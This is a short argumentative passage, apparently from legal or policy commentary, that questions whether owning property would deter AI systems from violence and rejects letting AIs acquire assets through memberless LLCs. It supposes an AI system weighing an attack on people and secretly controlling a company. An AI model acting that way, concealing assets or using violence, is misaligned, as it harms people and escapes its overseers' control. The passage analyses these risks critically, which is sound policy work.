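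The evidence for the theory that owning property would discourage an AI system from violence comes from analogies. Companies mostly prefer lawsuits to violence, and countries that trade heavily have some reason to avoid war, but the people who lead them have their own lives and savings at stake. Whether an AI system would value its property in the same way is unknown and may depend on how its developer trained it.

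Even if Salib and Goldstein are right, their argument does not support letting AI systems acquire property through a gap in LLC law. Trade would discourage an attack only if the AI expected to keep what it earned. An AI that secretly controlled a memberless company could not count on that, because a judge might dissolve the company once somebody noticed it.
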